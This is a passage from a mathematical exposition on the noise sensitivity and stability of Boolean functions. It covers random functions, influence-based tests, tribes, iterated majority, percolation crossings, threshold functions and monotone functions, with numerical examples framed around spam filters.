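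For the uniform draw that variance is 2^(−n), so the two readings agree. The annealed covariance is (1 − ε)^n, the sum of the average quenched covariance and 2^(−n). The two readings disagree if a single coin toss decides whether f always returns 1 or always returns −1. Each of these constant functions has covariance 0, so the draw is sensitive under the quenched reading. But f(x) and f(x') are always equal, and both values are equally likely, so the annealed covariance is 1.

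### Every flip pattern and nearly every input

The flip probability is an average over all the ways that noise can change a string. For a random function, each change has almost the same effect.

The inputs form 2^(n−1) pairs whose members differ only in bit i. In each pair the two outputs are independent fair coin flips, so they differ with probability 1/2. The influence of bit i is the fraction of pairs whose outputs differ, which is very close to 1/2, with a standard deviation of 0.0007 on 20 bits. The total influence is therefore close to n/2. Flipping a single bit changes the output about half the time, and flipping more bits doesn't raise that figure.

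The same pairing works for any fixed pattern of flips, since applying the pattern twice restores the original string. For each pattern, Caullery and Rodier add up the product of the outputs before and after the flips over all 2^n inputs. The largest absolute value of this sum among all nonempty patterns is the absolute indicator, which cryptographers use to judge how well a component of a cipher spreads a small change. Caullery and Rodier prove that for a random function the absolute indicator, divided by 2√(2^n ln 2^n), tends to 1 almost surely. So for each of the 2^n − 1 nonempty patterns, the fraction of inputs on which the output changes is within about √(n ln 2/2^n) of one half. This bound is about 0.004 for 20 bits and 5 × 10^(−15) for 101 bits.

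This extends the theorem well beyond independent flips. If the flip pattern is independent of the input, whatever its distribution, then the probability that a random function's output changes is half the probability that at least one bit flips, up to the same tiny error. The noise may flip neighbouring bits together, or always flip exactly q bits. Someone could even choose the pattern after seeing the whole table of f, as long as they chose it before the input was drawn.

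Under independent flips, parity's output changes more often than a random function's. At 101 bits and 1% noise, it changes 43.5% of the time, compared with 31.9% for a random function. Light noise usually flips one bit if it flips any, which always changes parity but changes a random function only half the time. In spectral terms, parity has all its weight at degree n, while a random function has its weight around n/2. But flipping a fixed set of bits either always changes parity or never does, so parity's absolute indicator is 2^n, the highest possible value.

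Caullery and Rodier also show that a function can seem random on one measure and not on another. A random function of the first n − 1 bits that ignores the last bit is still noise sensitive, with an average flip probability of (1 − (1 − ε)^(n−1))/2, but flipping the last bit never changes its output. Caullery and Rodier suggest the absolute indicator as a test for random number generators because it detects this kind of repetition, which the nonlinearity can miss.

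An input has n neighbours on the hypercube, and the chance that a random function gives all of them the same output as that input is 2^(−n). With 2^n inputs, a random function therefore has on average one input whose output no single flip can change. Even so, each class is mostly connected. Bollobás, Kohayakawa and Luczak, in *On the Evolution of Random Boolean Functions*, recount results of Saposhenko and Weber on the inputs where a random function returns 1. Nearly always, these form one large network, in which single flips can lead from any input to any other without leaving the class, plus possibly a few isolated inputs. The number of isolated inputs follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1/2 in the limit, so the whole class is connected with probability about e^(−1/2), or 61%.

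The definition of noise sensitivity allows a small share of exceptional inputs at which x still helps to predict the output after noise. A random function on many bits almost certainly has none. The prediction Tf(x), the average of f(x') over the noise, is a weighted sum of 2^n coin tosses, and the squared weights add up to s = ((1 − ε)² + ε²)^n. Chen uses a standard inequality for such sums, which bounds the chance that |Tf(x)| exceeds η by 2 exp(−η²/2s). Adding this bound over all 2^n inputs limits the chance that |Tf(x)| exceeds η at even one input. For 101 bits, ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, s is about 0.00004 and that chance is below 10^(−21). A random spam filter on 101 bits would therefore almost certainly label every possible message "spam" between 45% and 55% of the time under 5% noise.

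At 1% noise, the same filter changes its answer less often. Tf(x) is 0.362 f(x), from the cases where nothing flips, plus a random remainder of typical size 0.037, so its sign agrees with f(x) at practically every input. Given only the garbled message, the best guess at the filter's answer to the original is its answer to the garbled message, and that guess is wrong 31.9% of the time.

The remainder catches up with the main term only when nε² is large, a stronger condition than a large nε. Peters and colleagues calculate what happens in that range, for the function that returns the sign of Tf. Its total influence is on average about

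(n/π) arccos(2ε(1 − ε)/((1 − ε)² + ε²)),

which is always below the n/2 of the random function itself. With 1,000 bits and 10% noise it is about 430, against 500. Replacing a random function by its best noisy prediction therefore removes only a seventh of its boundary, even though noise at that rate leaves almost no covariance.

### How weak the noise can be

The formula (1 − ε)^n also applies when the noise rate εₙ falls as n grows. Since (1 − εₙ)^n is at most e^(−nεₙ), it tends to 0 whenever nεₙ, the average number of flipped bits, tends to infinity. If nεₙ tends to a constant c, then (1 − εₙ)^n tends to e^(−c), and so does the covariance. More generally, if nεₙ does not tend to infinity, it stays below some constant for infinitely many n, so the covariance cannot tend to 0. A random sequence of functions therefore stays noise sensitive exactly when nεₙ tends to infinity.

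Proving that this holds almost surely requires a variance bound instead of Markov's inequality. Suppose nεₙ grows as slowly as ln ln n. The average covariance is then about 1/ln n, and these values have an infinite sum, so the Borel–Cantelli lemma cannot be applied to the Markov bounds. The variance is at most 2 · 2^(−n) at every noise rate. These bounds have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the difference between E[fₙ(x)fₙ(x')] and (1 − εₙ)^n tends to 0.

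The table gives average flip probabilities of random functions. Moving one row down and one column to the left, from 1% to 0.1%, keeps nε the same and hardly changes the flip probability.

| Bits | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 4.8% | 20.1% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 31.7% | 49.7% |
| 1,000 | 31.6% | 49.998% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 49.998% | 50% | 50% |

For nearly every Boolean function on 10,000 bits, noise that corrupts an average of one bit in a thousand is about as likely to change the output as to leave it the same. The same noise rarely changes the output of a random function on 10 bits, even though that function is just as random.

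Jonasson and colleagues call a sequence quantitatively noise sensitive at level εₙ if its covariance tends to 0 when the noise rate is εₙ. The faster εₙ can fall, the stronger the property. They note that the networks they study cannot have it unless nεₙ tends to infinity, since otherwise the noise may leave the input unchanged. The same limit applies to any sequence of functions whose variance does not vanish. Every parity has degree at most n, so the covariance is always at least (1 − 2ε)^n times the variance. When nεₙ tends to c, that lower bound tends to e^(−2c) times the variance, and parity attains it. For a random function, the factor is e^(−c) at the same noise. When the noise flips one bit on average (c = 1), the output changes with probability 43.2% for parity and 31.6% for a random function. Random functions are therefore noise sensitive down to the smallest possible scale, 1/n,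 where they differ from parity only by the factor of 2 in the exponent.

The first proof assumes only that the outputs at any two different strings are independent fair coin tosses. A neural network with random weights is also a random Boolean function, but Jonasson and colleagues note that it has a very specific form. Its outputs at two similar inputs are generally correlated, so this proof does not apply to it.

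### Biased coins

A real spam filter might flag far fewer than half of all messages. Bollobás and colleagues study a random function whose outputs are still independent, but each equals 1 with probability p, which need not be 1/2. If the outputs are 1 and −1, each has mean m = 2p − 1.

If noise changes the string, f(x) and f(x') are independent coins with mean m, so their product averages m². The average of E[f(x)f(x')] is then (1 − ε)^n + (1 − (1 − ε)^n)m². The square of the mean output averages m² + (1 − m²)/2^n. Subtracting, and using 1 − m² = 4p(1 − p), gives

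average covariance = 4p(1 − p) [(1 − ε)^n − 2^(−n)].

The bias multiplies the covariance by a constant but does not change the exponential rate or the 1/n noise scale. The first proof therefore applies unchanged, so for any fixed p the sequence is almost surely noise sensitive. The average flip probability becomes 2p(1 − p)(1 − (1 − ε)^n), which approaches 2p(1 − p) instead of 1/2.

If the random filter flags 10% of all messages, with 101 features and 1% noise, its answer changes 11.5% of the time, compared with 31.9% for fair coins. The rate is lower because the filter rarely flags anything. Noise removes the flag from 57% of flagged messages and adds one to 6.4% of the others. With heavier noise, the filter would still flag 10% of messages, but the chance that it flags an originally flagged message again would fall to 10%, the same as for any other message.

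## How can one tell whether a given function is noise sensitive?

For a single classifier, measurement is enough. Draw 10,000 random inputs, add noise to each, and count how often the output changes. The count gives the flip probability to within about one percentage point. A statement about a whole sequence of functions needs a proof, and the spectral criterion is awkward to check directly, because a function of n bits has 2^n Fourier coefficients. Benjamini and colleagues found a test that needs only the n influences:

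if the sum of the squared influences of fₙ tends to 0 as n grows, the sequence is noise sensitive.

Small influences can make a function noise sensitive, even though they mean that a single flip rarely changes the output. Benjamini and colleagues call it paradoxical that, among monotone functions whose bits all have the same influence, those with the largest influence are the least sensitive. An older theorem of Kahn, Kalai and Linial partly explains this. If no influence of f exceeds δ, the total influence is at least a constant times Var f × ln(1/δ). Total influence is also the average degree of the Fourier expansion, so tiny influences raise the average degree, and noise destroys terms of high degree.

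### From rare pivots to high degrees

The proof applies the same idea to one bit at a time. Let Dᵢ(x) be half the difference between f(x) and the value of f after flipping bit i. It is 1 or −1 when bit i is pivotal and 0 otherwise, so its mean square is the influence Iᵢ. Flipping bit i changes the sign of only the parities that contain it, so the expansion of Dᵢ consists of exactly the terms in the expansion of f that contain bit i.

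Now apply noise to Dᵢ, and write ρ for 1 − 2ε. Noise never increases a mean square, but that alone is too weak to prove anything. Hypercontractivity is a much stronger statement, which Bonami and Beckner proved for the hypercube. For any function g,

average of (Tg)² ≤ (average of |g|^(1+ρ²))^(2/(1+ρ²)).

A function that is nonzero on very few inputs cannot have much of its weight at low degrees. Every power of |Dᵢ| is 0 or 1 and averages to Iᵢ, so after noise the mean square of Dᵢ is at most Iᵢ^(2/(1+ρ²)). At ρ = 1/2 the exponent is 1.6. If bit i is pivotal for one input in 10,000, the mean square of Dᵢ is 0.0001, and noise cuts it to at most 0.0001^1.6, or 0.4% of its original value. A term of degree 1 keeps 25% of its square under the same noise, so terms of degree 1 hold at most 1.6% of the weight of Dᵢ.

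Adding up the bits completes the argument. A set S of bits appears in Dᵢ for each of its members, so the weight of f at degrees 1 to M is at most the weight of all the Dᵢ together at those degrees. Each such term keeps at least ρ^(2M) of its square under noise, and so

W₁ + … + W_M ≤ ρ^(−2M) × Σ Iᵢ^(2/(1+ρ²)).

Suppose that the sum of squared influences is at most n^(−1/4), and let ρ² = 1/8. Hölder's inequality bounds the sum on the right by n^(1/9) × (n^(−1/4))^(8/9) = n^(−1/9), so the weight up to degree M is at most 8^M × n^(−1/9). This bound tends to 0 for any fixed M, so the sequence is noise sensitive. It still tends to 0 if M grows like a small multiple of ln n, so the noise rate ε may shrink with n as long as ε ln n tends to infinity. The same argument works for any other negative power of n, with a smaller ρ.

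If the sum of squared influences falls more slowly than every power of n, the factor n^(1/9) makes the estimate too weak. For that case, Benjamini and colleagues use a method of Talagrand's to show that a monotone function with H as its sum of squared influences has W_k ≤ C_k × H × (ln 1/H)^(k−1), where C_k does not depend on n. A function that is not monotone can be made monotone by going through the bits in turn and, for each pair of inputs that differ only in the current bit, putting the larger of the two outputs where that bit is 1. This procedure raises no influence and never lowers the covariance under noise, so the original function is at least as sensitive as the monotone one.

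In *Quantitative Relation Between Noise Sensitivity and Influences* (2010), Keller and Kindler shortened the proof of Talagrand's estimate and extended it to functions that are not monotone. Their bound on the covariance doesn't depend on n, is tight for certain parameters, and also holds for biased bits. *Finitary Boolean functions* (2019) obtains the original theorem from this bound as an immediate corollary. Caravenna and Donadini proved a version of the theorem for more general kinds of noise in 2025, and *Noise sensitivity in last-passage percolation* (2026) replaces part of the usual argument to get a version for two functions at once.

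### When the converse holds

For a monotone function, the coefficient of a single bit equals that bit's influence, so the sum of squared influences is the weight W₁. W₁ must tend to 0 in a noise sensitive sequence, so the test is exact for monotone functions. A monotone sequence is noise sensitive if and only if the sum tends to 0. Therefore, if its weight at degree 1 tends to 0, its weight at degree 2 does too. This can fail for other functions, such as the product x₁x₂, which has all its weight at degree 2 and changes under noise with probability only about 2ε.

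*Is 'being above the median' a noise sensitive property?* (2023) uses this equivalence to study a question of Benjamini's. In a network where each edge takes a random time to cross, is the event that a journey takes longer than its median time noise sensitive? Slowing an edge cannot shorten a journey, so the event is monotone, and its influences therefore determine whether it is noise sensitive.

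Without monotonicity, a large sum of squared influences doesn't determine whether a function is noise sensitive. The sum is n for parity and about n/4 for a random function, and both are noise sensitive, while x₁x₂ has sum 2 and is noise stable. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at least I(f)²/n, so it can tend to zero, as the test requires, only if the total influence is small compared with √n. Nearly all Boolean functions have a total influence near n/2, so the test misses nearly all noise sensitive functions. It is still useful for the structured functions that people write down.

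Benjamini and colleagues give a second exact test for monotone functions. A sequence of monotone functions is noise sensitive if and only if the functions' largest correlation with any weighted majority (the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs, with positive weights) tends to 0.

### Lists, trees and majorities

Ordinary majority is monotone, and its weight at degree 1 stays near 2/π (about 0.64) as n grows, so it fails the influence test and is not noise sensitive.

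Ben-Or and Linial's tribes function resembles a crude spam filter. It divides the features into lists of s features each and flags a message if it contains every feature on at least one list. With 20 lists of 5 features, it ignores the last of our 101 features and flags 47% of messages. A listed feature is pivotal when the other four on its list are present and no other list is complete, which has probability (1/2)⁴ × (31/32)^19, or 3.4%. The sum of the squares of these probabilities is 100 × 0.034², about 0.12.

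To keep the output balanced as n grows, the lists must lengthen slowly, with s close to log₂ n − log₂ ln n. Each influence is then about ln n/n, and the sum of their squares is about (ln n)²/n. This tends to 0, so Tribes is noise sensitive. No balanced function can have a sum of smaller order, a lower bound that Garban and Steif set as an exercise.

The filter with 101 features nevertheless withstands noise well. At a noise rate of 1% its answer changes 3.3% of the time, against 5.4% for majority, the noise stable rule. To see when sensitivity takes over, consider one list. It is complete before the noise with probability 2^(−s), complete after the noise with the same probability, and complete both times with probability 2^(−s)(1 − ε)^s. Multiplying over roughly 2^s ln 2 independent lists gives, for a balanced function with long lists,

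covariance ≈ 2^((1−ε)^s) − 1.

This tends to 0 only when εs, the average number of flips on a list, tends to infinity. At 1% noise, the probability that the filter's output flips reaches 40% when each list has 133 features, and a balanced filter with lists that long has about 10^42 features.

Iterated majority divides 3^t bits into groups of three, replaces each group by its majority, and repeats this for t rounds, until one value is left. A bit is pivotal if, in every round, the other two values in the group it feeds into disagree. These disagreements are independent and each has probability 1/2, so each bit has influence 2^(−t). The squared influences sum to 3^t × 4^(−t) = (3/4)^t, which tends to 0 as t grows, so the function is noise sensitive.

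Here a direct calculation is possible too. Three-bit majority has weight 3/4 at degree 1 and 1/4 at degree 3. If the values entering a round have correlation ρ with their noisy copies, the values leaving it have correlation

3ρ/4 + ρ³/4.

For ρ strictly between 0 and 1, ρ³ is smaller than ρ, so every round lowers the correlation. It can only settle at 0 or 1, and because it starts below 1 it falls to 0. In terms of flip probabilities, a small p becomes about 3p/2 after each round. Starting from 1% noise gives these results:

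| Rounds | Bits | Sum of squared influences | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 | 0.316 | 4.7% |
| 8 | 6,561 | 0.100 | 17.0% |
| 12 | 531,441 | 0.032 | 35.1% |
| 16 | 43 million | 0.010 | 45.0% |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 0.003 | 48.4% |

### Percolation crossings

The influence test was developed for percolation. The calculation is simplest on the triangular lattice, where the coin tosses open or close hexagonal tiles instead of the edges of a grid. A square region N tiles wide has about N² input bits. The output is again 1 if an open path joins the left side to the right side. Either such a path exists or a path of closed tiles joins the top to the bottom, but never both.

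Opening a pivotal tile creates a crossing, so open paths run from the tile to the left and right sides. Closing it leaves no crossing, so some closed path joins top to bottom. That path must pass through the tile, or it would block the crossing even with the tile open. Four arms therefore meet at a pivotal tile, alternately open and closed, and each reaches the edge of the region.

Long arms of alternating type are rare. Smirnov and Werner proved that four of them reach distance R from a given tile with probability R^(−5/4), up to factors that grow or shrink more slowly than any power of R. A tile near the middle has arms of length about N, so its influence is about N^(−5/4). Tiles near a side need only three arms and tiles near a corner only two, but those arms have to fit into a half-plane or a quarter-plane. Garban and Steif show that this makes them rarer still, so the same bound holds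 for every tile. The sum of squared influences is at most about

N² × (N^(−5/4))² = N^(−1/2),

which tends to 0, and the crossing function is noise sensitive. For N = 1,000, ignoring constant factors, the influence is about 0.00018 and the sum about 0.03. The million influences add up to about N^(3/4), or 178.

The argument works for any exponent above 1, not just 5/4. If the influence is N^(−a), the sum of squared influences is N^(2−2a), which tends to 0 when a > 1. The argument therefore also works for the square grid, where the proof of the value 5/4 doesn't apply but an earlier estimate of Kesten's gives an exponent above 1.

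### Functions that one can compute from few bits

Benjamini and colleagues preferred a different proof of the same conclusion. They explored the open paths from the left side, tossing the coin for an edge only when the exploration reached it. The exploration rarely gets far into the right half, so whether a crossing exists depends on few of the coins there. The crossing is therefore nearly uncorrelated with any majority vote among those edges. For a monotone function, this implies that the influences are small.

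Schramm and Steif, in *Quantitative noise sensitivity and exceptional times for percolation*, turned the exploration into a test of its own. Consider an algorithm that reads the bits of x one at a time, chooses each next bit from what it has read so far and perhaps some extra coin tosses, and stops when the output is certain. Its revealment δ is the largest probability, over all bits, that it reads a given bit. Schramm and Steif proved that

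W_k ≤ kδ for every degree k ≥ 1.

If functions fₙ have algorithms whose revealment δ tends to 0, the sequence is noise sensitive. The test doesn't assume monotonicity, and its proof doesn't use hypercontractivity. Let g be the part of f at degree k, so that W_k is the average of f × g. Once the algorithm stops, f is known, so replacing g by its average given the bits read doesn't change the average of f × g. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, W_k² is at most the mean square of this conditional average. A term of g contributes to the conditional average only if the algorithm has read at least one of the term's k bits, because an untouched term still averages to zero. Careful counting with Parseval's theorem shows that the mean square is at most kδW_k, so W_k ≤ kδ.

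Iterated majority is a good example. In each group of three, the algorithm evaluates two values chosen at random, and evaluates the third only if those two disagree. It therefore needs a given value with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. With t rounds of majority, it reads each bit with probability (5/6)^t, which tends to 0 as t grows. For 8 rounds this probability is 23%, which is an upper bound on the Fourier weight at degree 1. The true weight is 10%.

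For crossings, the algorithm walks along the border between open and closed tiles and tosses coins only for the tiles it meets. It reads a tile far from the boundary only if an open arm and a closed arm lead away from it. Two such arms reach distance R with probability about R^(−1/4). The walk always reads its starting tile, so Schramm and Steif choose the starting point at random on the right side and run one walk upwards and another downwards. The revealment is then about N^(−1/4).

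The bound also shows how little noise is needed. The weights up to degree K sum to at most about K²δ/2, and noise at rate ε multiplies the rest by at most (1 − 2ε)^K. With δ = N^(−1/4), K can be almost N^(1/8), so the covariance tends to 0 at any noise rate N^(−γ) with γ below 1/8. The influence argument doesn't cover noise this small, because it needs ε ln N to tend to infinity. This improvement led to a result about percolation that changes in time, where every tile re-tosses its coin at random moments. At any fixed time there is almost surely no infinite open cluster, but Schramm and Steif showed that on the triangular lattice there are exceptional times at which one exists.

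Some noise sensitive functions have no algorithm with small revealment. Parity is one, since its output stays uncertain until the last bit is read. A monotone example is the function that detects whether a random network of n nodes contains a group of about 2 log₂ n mutually linked nodes. It passes the influence test, but Garban and Steif show that any algorithm must read a fixed share of the links on average. O'Donnell and Servedio proved that an algorithm for any monotone function reads at least I(f)² bits on average, which is 65 of the 101 bits for majority. For crossings, the bound is N^(3/2) of the N² tiles, so the revealment is at least N^(−1/2), and the calculation above cannot reach noise rates below N^(−1/4).

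### The exact amount of noise

The crossing function cannot be sensitive to arbitrarily weak noise. Its flip probability is at most ε times the total influence, and so tends to 0 when ε is much smaller than N^(−3/4). Benjamini and colleagues asked whether sensitivity begins at that noise level. Garban, Pete and Schramm proved in 2010 that it does on the triangular lattice, where the covariance tends to 0 as soon as ε is much larger than N^(−3/4), again up to factors weaker than any power of N. This threshold is about 0.6% for a region 1,000 tiles wide and about 0.003% for one a million tiles wide.

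Whether a function is noise sensitive depends on how its pivotal bits are spread over the inputs, not just on their average number. In percolation, a simple argument suggests that the output should become unpredictable once noise is likely to hit pivotal tiles, of which there are N^(3/4) on average. The same argument fails for majority, which has about 0.8√n pivotal bits on average but is noise stable. For majority on 101 bits, 84% of inputs have no pivotal bit, and the rest, where the majority wins by one vote, have 51. Pivotal tiles in percolation are not concentrated on a few inputs in this way.

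The table compares the functions by their number of bits n, which is about N² for crossings. The last column gives the noise rate above which the covariance tends to 0.

| Function | Sum of squared influences | Total influence | Noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 2/π | 0.8 n^(1/2) | none |
| Tribes | (ln n)²/n | ln n | 1/ln n |
| Iterated majority | n^(−0.26) | n^(0.37) | n^(−0.37) |
| Crossing, triangular lattice | n^(−1/4) | n^(3/8) | n^(−3/8) |
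| Random function | n/4 | n/2 | 1/n |
| Parity | n | n | 1/n |

The table shows that smaller influences don't make a function more noise sensitive, which answers a question Garban and Steif pose as an exercise. Tribes has by far the smallest sum of squared influences, yet it needs the most noise of all the sensitive functions listed. The sum of squares helps decide whether a sequence of functions is sensitive, but the total influence sets a lower bound on the noise needed.

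In their proof, Garban, Pete and Schramm draw a random set of tiles, choosing the set S with probability f̂(S)², which works because the squared Fourier coefficients add up to 1. They proved that this set, when it isn't empty, nearly always has about N^(3/4) tiles. It closely resembles the set of pivotal tiles, because any one tile, or any pair of tiles, is equally likely to belong to either. But Shmalo (2026), in *Entropy and singularity of spectral and pivotal sets in planar percolation*, proved that the two are easy to tell apart. Three tiles that touch one another are never all pivotal, since a path could take a shortcut across them, but the set drawn using the Fourier coefficients contains such a triple with probability tending to 1.

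Later work has moved in two other directions. Lubetzky and Steif (2015), in *Strong noise sensitivity and random graphs*, study a stricter property. A witness is a minimal set of bits that forces the output to be 1 when they are all 1. A function is strongly noise sensitive if, even given that all the bits of a particular witness were 1 before the noise, the output afterwards is 1 with nearly its usual probability. Tribes has this property because a witness is a single complete list, and noise almost surely changes at least one bit of a long list to 0. Iterated majority does not. In each group on the path to the output, a witness fixes two of the three values. If each of those two is still 1 with probability p after noise and the third is a fair coin, the majority is 1 with probability p² + p(1 − p) = p. The output is therefore still 1 with probability 1 − ε after any number of rounds. The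 second direction avoids the spectrum. *Noise sensitivity of crossings for high temperature Ising model* (2025) describes a second proof of the N^(−3/4) theorem, published in 2023, which tracks the effect of noise through differential inequalities modelled on Kesten's work. One reason for seeking this proof was that Fourier methods are fragile when the model changes. In the Ising model, for instance, neighbouring bits are correlated, so the parities lose the independence that the hypercube formulas require.

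## Which kinds of function are usually stable?

Almost all Boolean functions are noise sensitive, but almost all are also too complex for any computer to compute. A model whose parameters fill B bits of memory can compute at most 2^B functions, because each setting of the memory gives one function. For example, a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters has 1.6 × 10^13 bits of memory, so it can compute at most 2^(1.6 × 10^13) functions. There are 2^(2^100) Boolean functions on 100-bit inputs, and 2^100 is about 1.3 × 10^30.

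All of the model's functions could therefore be exceptions to a rule that holds for almost all functions. If we start from the dictator x₁, choose 1% of the inputs, and set the outputs there arbitrarily, we get 2^(1.3 × 10^28) possible functions, vastly more than the model can compute. Each of them changes its output at most 3% of the time under 1% noise, because the output can change only if noise flips x₁ or if the original or noisy input is among the chosen 1%.

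The same counting applies to circuits. A circuit is a sequence of gates, each of which takes the AND or the OR of two earlier results, or the NOT of one. It can be described by listing each gate's type and inputs. Jukna (2012), in *Boolean Function Complexity*, counts these descriptions to show that circuits with t gates compute at most t^t e^(2t+4n) functions. For t = 2^n/n this is a share of all functions that tends to zero as n grows, and almost every function on 100 bits needs more than 10^28 gates. Shannon proved a similar theorem for networks of switches in *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949). Lupanov later showed that (1 + o(1)) 2^n/n gates are enough for any function, so almost all functions need about as many gates as the hardest one.

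Functions that are easy to compute can still be unstable. A circuit with fewer than 400 gates computes the parity of 100 bits, and its output changes 43.4% of the time at 1% noise. We therefore can't tell whether the functions a model can compute are stable just from a result about almost all functions, or from the fact that they are easy to compute. It helps to know which class a function comes from.

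### Threshold functions

Many simple spam filters are threshold functions, which compare a weighted sum of the bits with a fixed number. Benjamini and colleagues proved that all threshold functions are stable together, with a flip probability of at most a constant times ε^(1/4), whatever the weights and however many bits there are. They asked for the best exponent. Peres, in *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority*, showed that it is 1/2:

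flip probability ≤ 2√ε.

The exponent cannot be improved, since majority's flip probability is about (2/π)√ε for light noise.

The proof is short, and easiest to follow in a simplified version from O'Donnell's textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, where he credits it to Parikshit Gopalan. Let ε = 1/100. Throw each of the n bits into one of 100 bins at random, then pick one bin at random and flip every bit in it. Each bit flips with probability 1/100, independently of the others, so this is the same as adding 1% noise.

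Suppose that, before the flip, each bin gets a random sign and all its bits are multiplied by that sign. The string is still uniform, so no probabilities change. If the original bits and the bins are fixed and only the 100 signs vary, the weighted sum is w₁s₁ + … + w₁₀₀s₁₀₀, where w_j is the sign of bin j and s_j is the total that its original bits contribute. The output is therefore a threshold function of the 100 signs, and flipping a bin reverses one sign. However many bits the original function has, its flip probability is the total influence of such a 100-bit function divided by 100, averaged over the original strings and the assignments of bits to bins.

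The last step is to bound the total influence of a threshold function g on m bits. Flipping the sign of each bit that has a negative weight makes g monotone and doesn't change its influences. For a monotone function, the influence of bit j is the average of g(w)w_j, so the total influence is the average of g(w)(w₁ + … + w_m). Since g is 1 or −1, this is at most the average of |w₁ + … + w_m|, which is at most √m. Dividing by m gives a bound of 1/√m, which equals √ε when 1/ε is a whole number. Otherwise, rounding 1/ε down to get m raises the bound by a factor of at most √1.5.

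For m = 100, the average of |w₁ + … + w₁₀₀| is 7.96, so at 1% noise no threshold function on any number of bits changes its output more than 8.0% of the time.

Suppose a spam filter combines the answers of s threshold functions by some arbitrary rule. Its output can change only if at least one of the s answers changes, so its flip probability is at most s times the bound for one of them. These filters are therefore also stable when s is fixed, but they need not be when s grows. For example, suppose we split the bits into ten long blocks, take the majority of each, and multiply the ten results. At 1% noise the output changes about 37% of the time, although each majority changes only 6.4% of the time.

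A filter might also give weight to combinations, such as a link in a message from a new sender. It is then a polynomial threshold function, the sign of a polynomial of degree k in the bits. The argument with bins still works, but it needs a bound on total influence, which was hard to prove. Gotsman and Linial conjectured in 1990 that for fixed k the total influence is at most of order √n. O'Donnell reports that there was no progress for close to 20 years, even for k = 2, until two groups proved weaker bounds that were enough for stability. Kane then proved the conjectured bound up to logarithmic factors, which gives a flip probability of at most √ε times a power of log(1/ε). So the class is stable for every fixed degree. The degree has to stay fixed because nearly every Boolean function is a polynomial threshold function of degree about n/2.

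### Where majority stands

Benjamini and colleagues conjectured that majority is the least stable threshold function. This is false from five bits onwards, where the sign of 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ is less stable at some noise rates. *When Majority Fails* (Kamath, Kumar and Manurangsi, 2026) determines almost exactly when the conjecture holds. On 101 bits, majority is the least stable balanced threshold function at noise rates below 0.037%, but not at any rate between 0.042% and 50%. The 101-bit counterexample agrees with majority on all but two of the 2^101 inputs, so their flip probabilities differ negligibly. A weaker conjecture remains open, that no balanced threshold function has a flip probability above majority's limit as the number of bits grows, arccos(1 − 2ε)/π. If true, it would lower the upper bound on the flip probability at 1% noise from 8.0% to 6.4%.

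Among balanced functions in which no single bit has much influence, majority is essentially the most stable. Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz proved that if f is balanced and every influence is at most τ, its flip probability is at least arccos(1 − 2ε)/π, minus an error that vanishes as τ tends to 0. Dictators have a lower flip probability only because they depend on one bit.

The proof is simple for heavy noise. When ε is close to 1/2, the covariance is almost exactly (1 − 2ε)W₁, so the most stable function is the one with the most Fourier weight at degree 1. Let L(x) be the degree-1 part of f. Then W₁ is the average of f(x)L(x), which is at most the average of |L(x)|. If no coefficient is large, L behaves like a Gaussian with variance W₁, and the average of |L(x)| is √(2/π) × √W₁. This gives W₁ ≤ √(2/π) × √W₁, so W₁ is at most 2/π, and majority attains this limit. The proof for lighter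 noise also compares bits with Gaussians but is much harder.

The theorem is not very informative for short strings. At 1% noise, tribes on 100 bits is more stable than majority, and by the approximate formula for its covariance it remains so until its lists have about ten features each, or roughly 7,000 bits in total. It therefore matters how fast the error shrinks as τ falls. In the original proof it shrinks only logarithmically. *Noise stability on the Boolean hypercube via a renormalized Brownian motion* (Eldan, Mikulincer and Raghavendra, 2022) gives a new proof in which it shrinks like a power of τ.

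The stability of other functions is also related to threshold functions. A monotone function keeps some of its covariance under noise only if it correlates with a threshold function. Mossel and Neeman (2016), in *Noise Stability and Correlation with Half Spaces*, extend this to all Boolean functions by showing that a function keeps some of its covariance only if it correlates with a threshold function after a random share of its bits is fixed. Fixing bits is necessary, because they construct functions that resist noise but have almost no correlation with any single threshold function. When the bits of these functions are fixed in different ways, the results correlate with different threshold functions.

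### Monotone functions

Monotone functions form a far larger class. Dedekind asked in 1897 how many there are on n bits, and the exact number is still known only up to n = 9, according to *Asymptotic enumeration via graph containers and entropy* (2025). For even n, we can get a lower bound from the middle layer, the C(n, n/2) strings with equally many 0s and 1s. No string in this layer lies above another, so a function that returns −1 on every string with fewer 1s and 1 on every string with more 1s is monotone whatever its outputs on the middle layer. There are therefore at least 2^C(n, n/2) monotone functions. On 100 bits this bound is about 2^(10^29).

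Korshunov found that this construction comes close to describing all monotone functions. According to *Dedekind's problem in the hypergrid* (2023), he determined the number of monotone functions up to a factor that tends to 1, and Sapozhenko gave another proof in 1989. Korshunov's survey *Monotone Boolean functions* (2003) covers the subject. The structure of these functions matters for their noise sensitivity. A string is a minimal one of f if f returns 1 on it but returns −1 when any one of its 1s is changed to −1. For even n, according to *On the Lyapunov Exponent of Monotone Boolean Networks*, almost all monotone functions have minimal ones only in layers n/2 − 1, n/2 and n/2 + 1, and return 1 on every string from layer n/2 + 2 upwards.

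f is stable because its flip probability is close to majority's. Every string on which f returns 1 is minimal or lies above a minimal one, so f returns −1 on all layers up to n/2 − 2. Outside the three middle layers, f therefore agrees with majority. Each layer holds at most a share of about 0.8/√n of all strings, so a uniform string lands in one of the three with probability at most about 2.4/√n. The noisy copy is also uniform, so the same bound applies to it. The outputs of f on x and x' therefore differ from those of majority with probability at most about 4.8/√n, and the flip probabilities of the two functions differ by no more than that. For any fixed noise rate ε, the flip probability of f tends to arccos(1 − 2ε)/π as n grows. For odd n, the free layer is one of the two nearest the middle, and the argument is the same.

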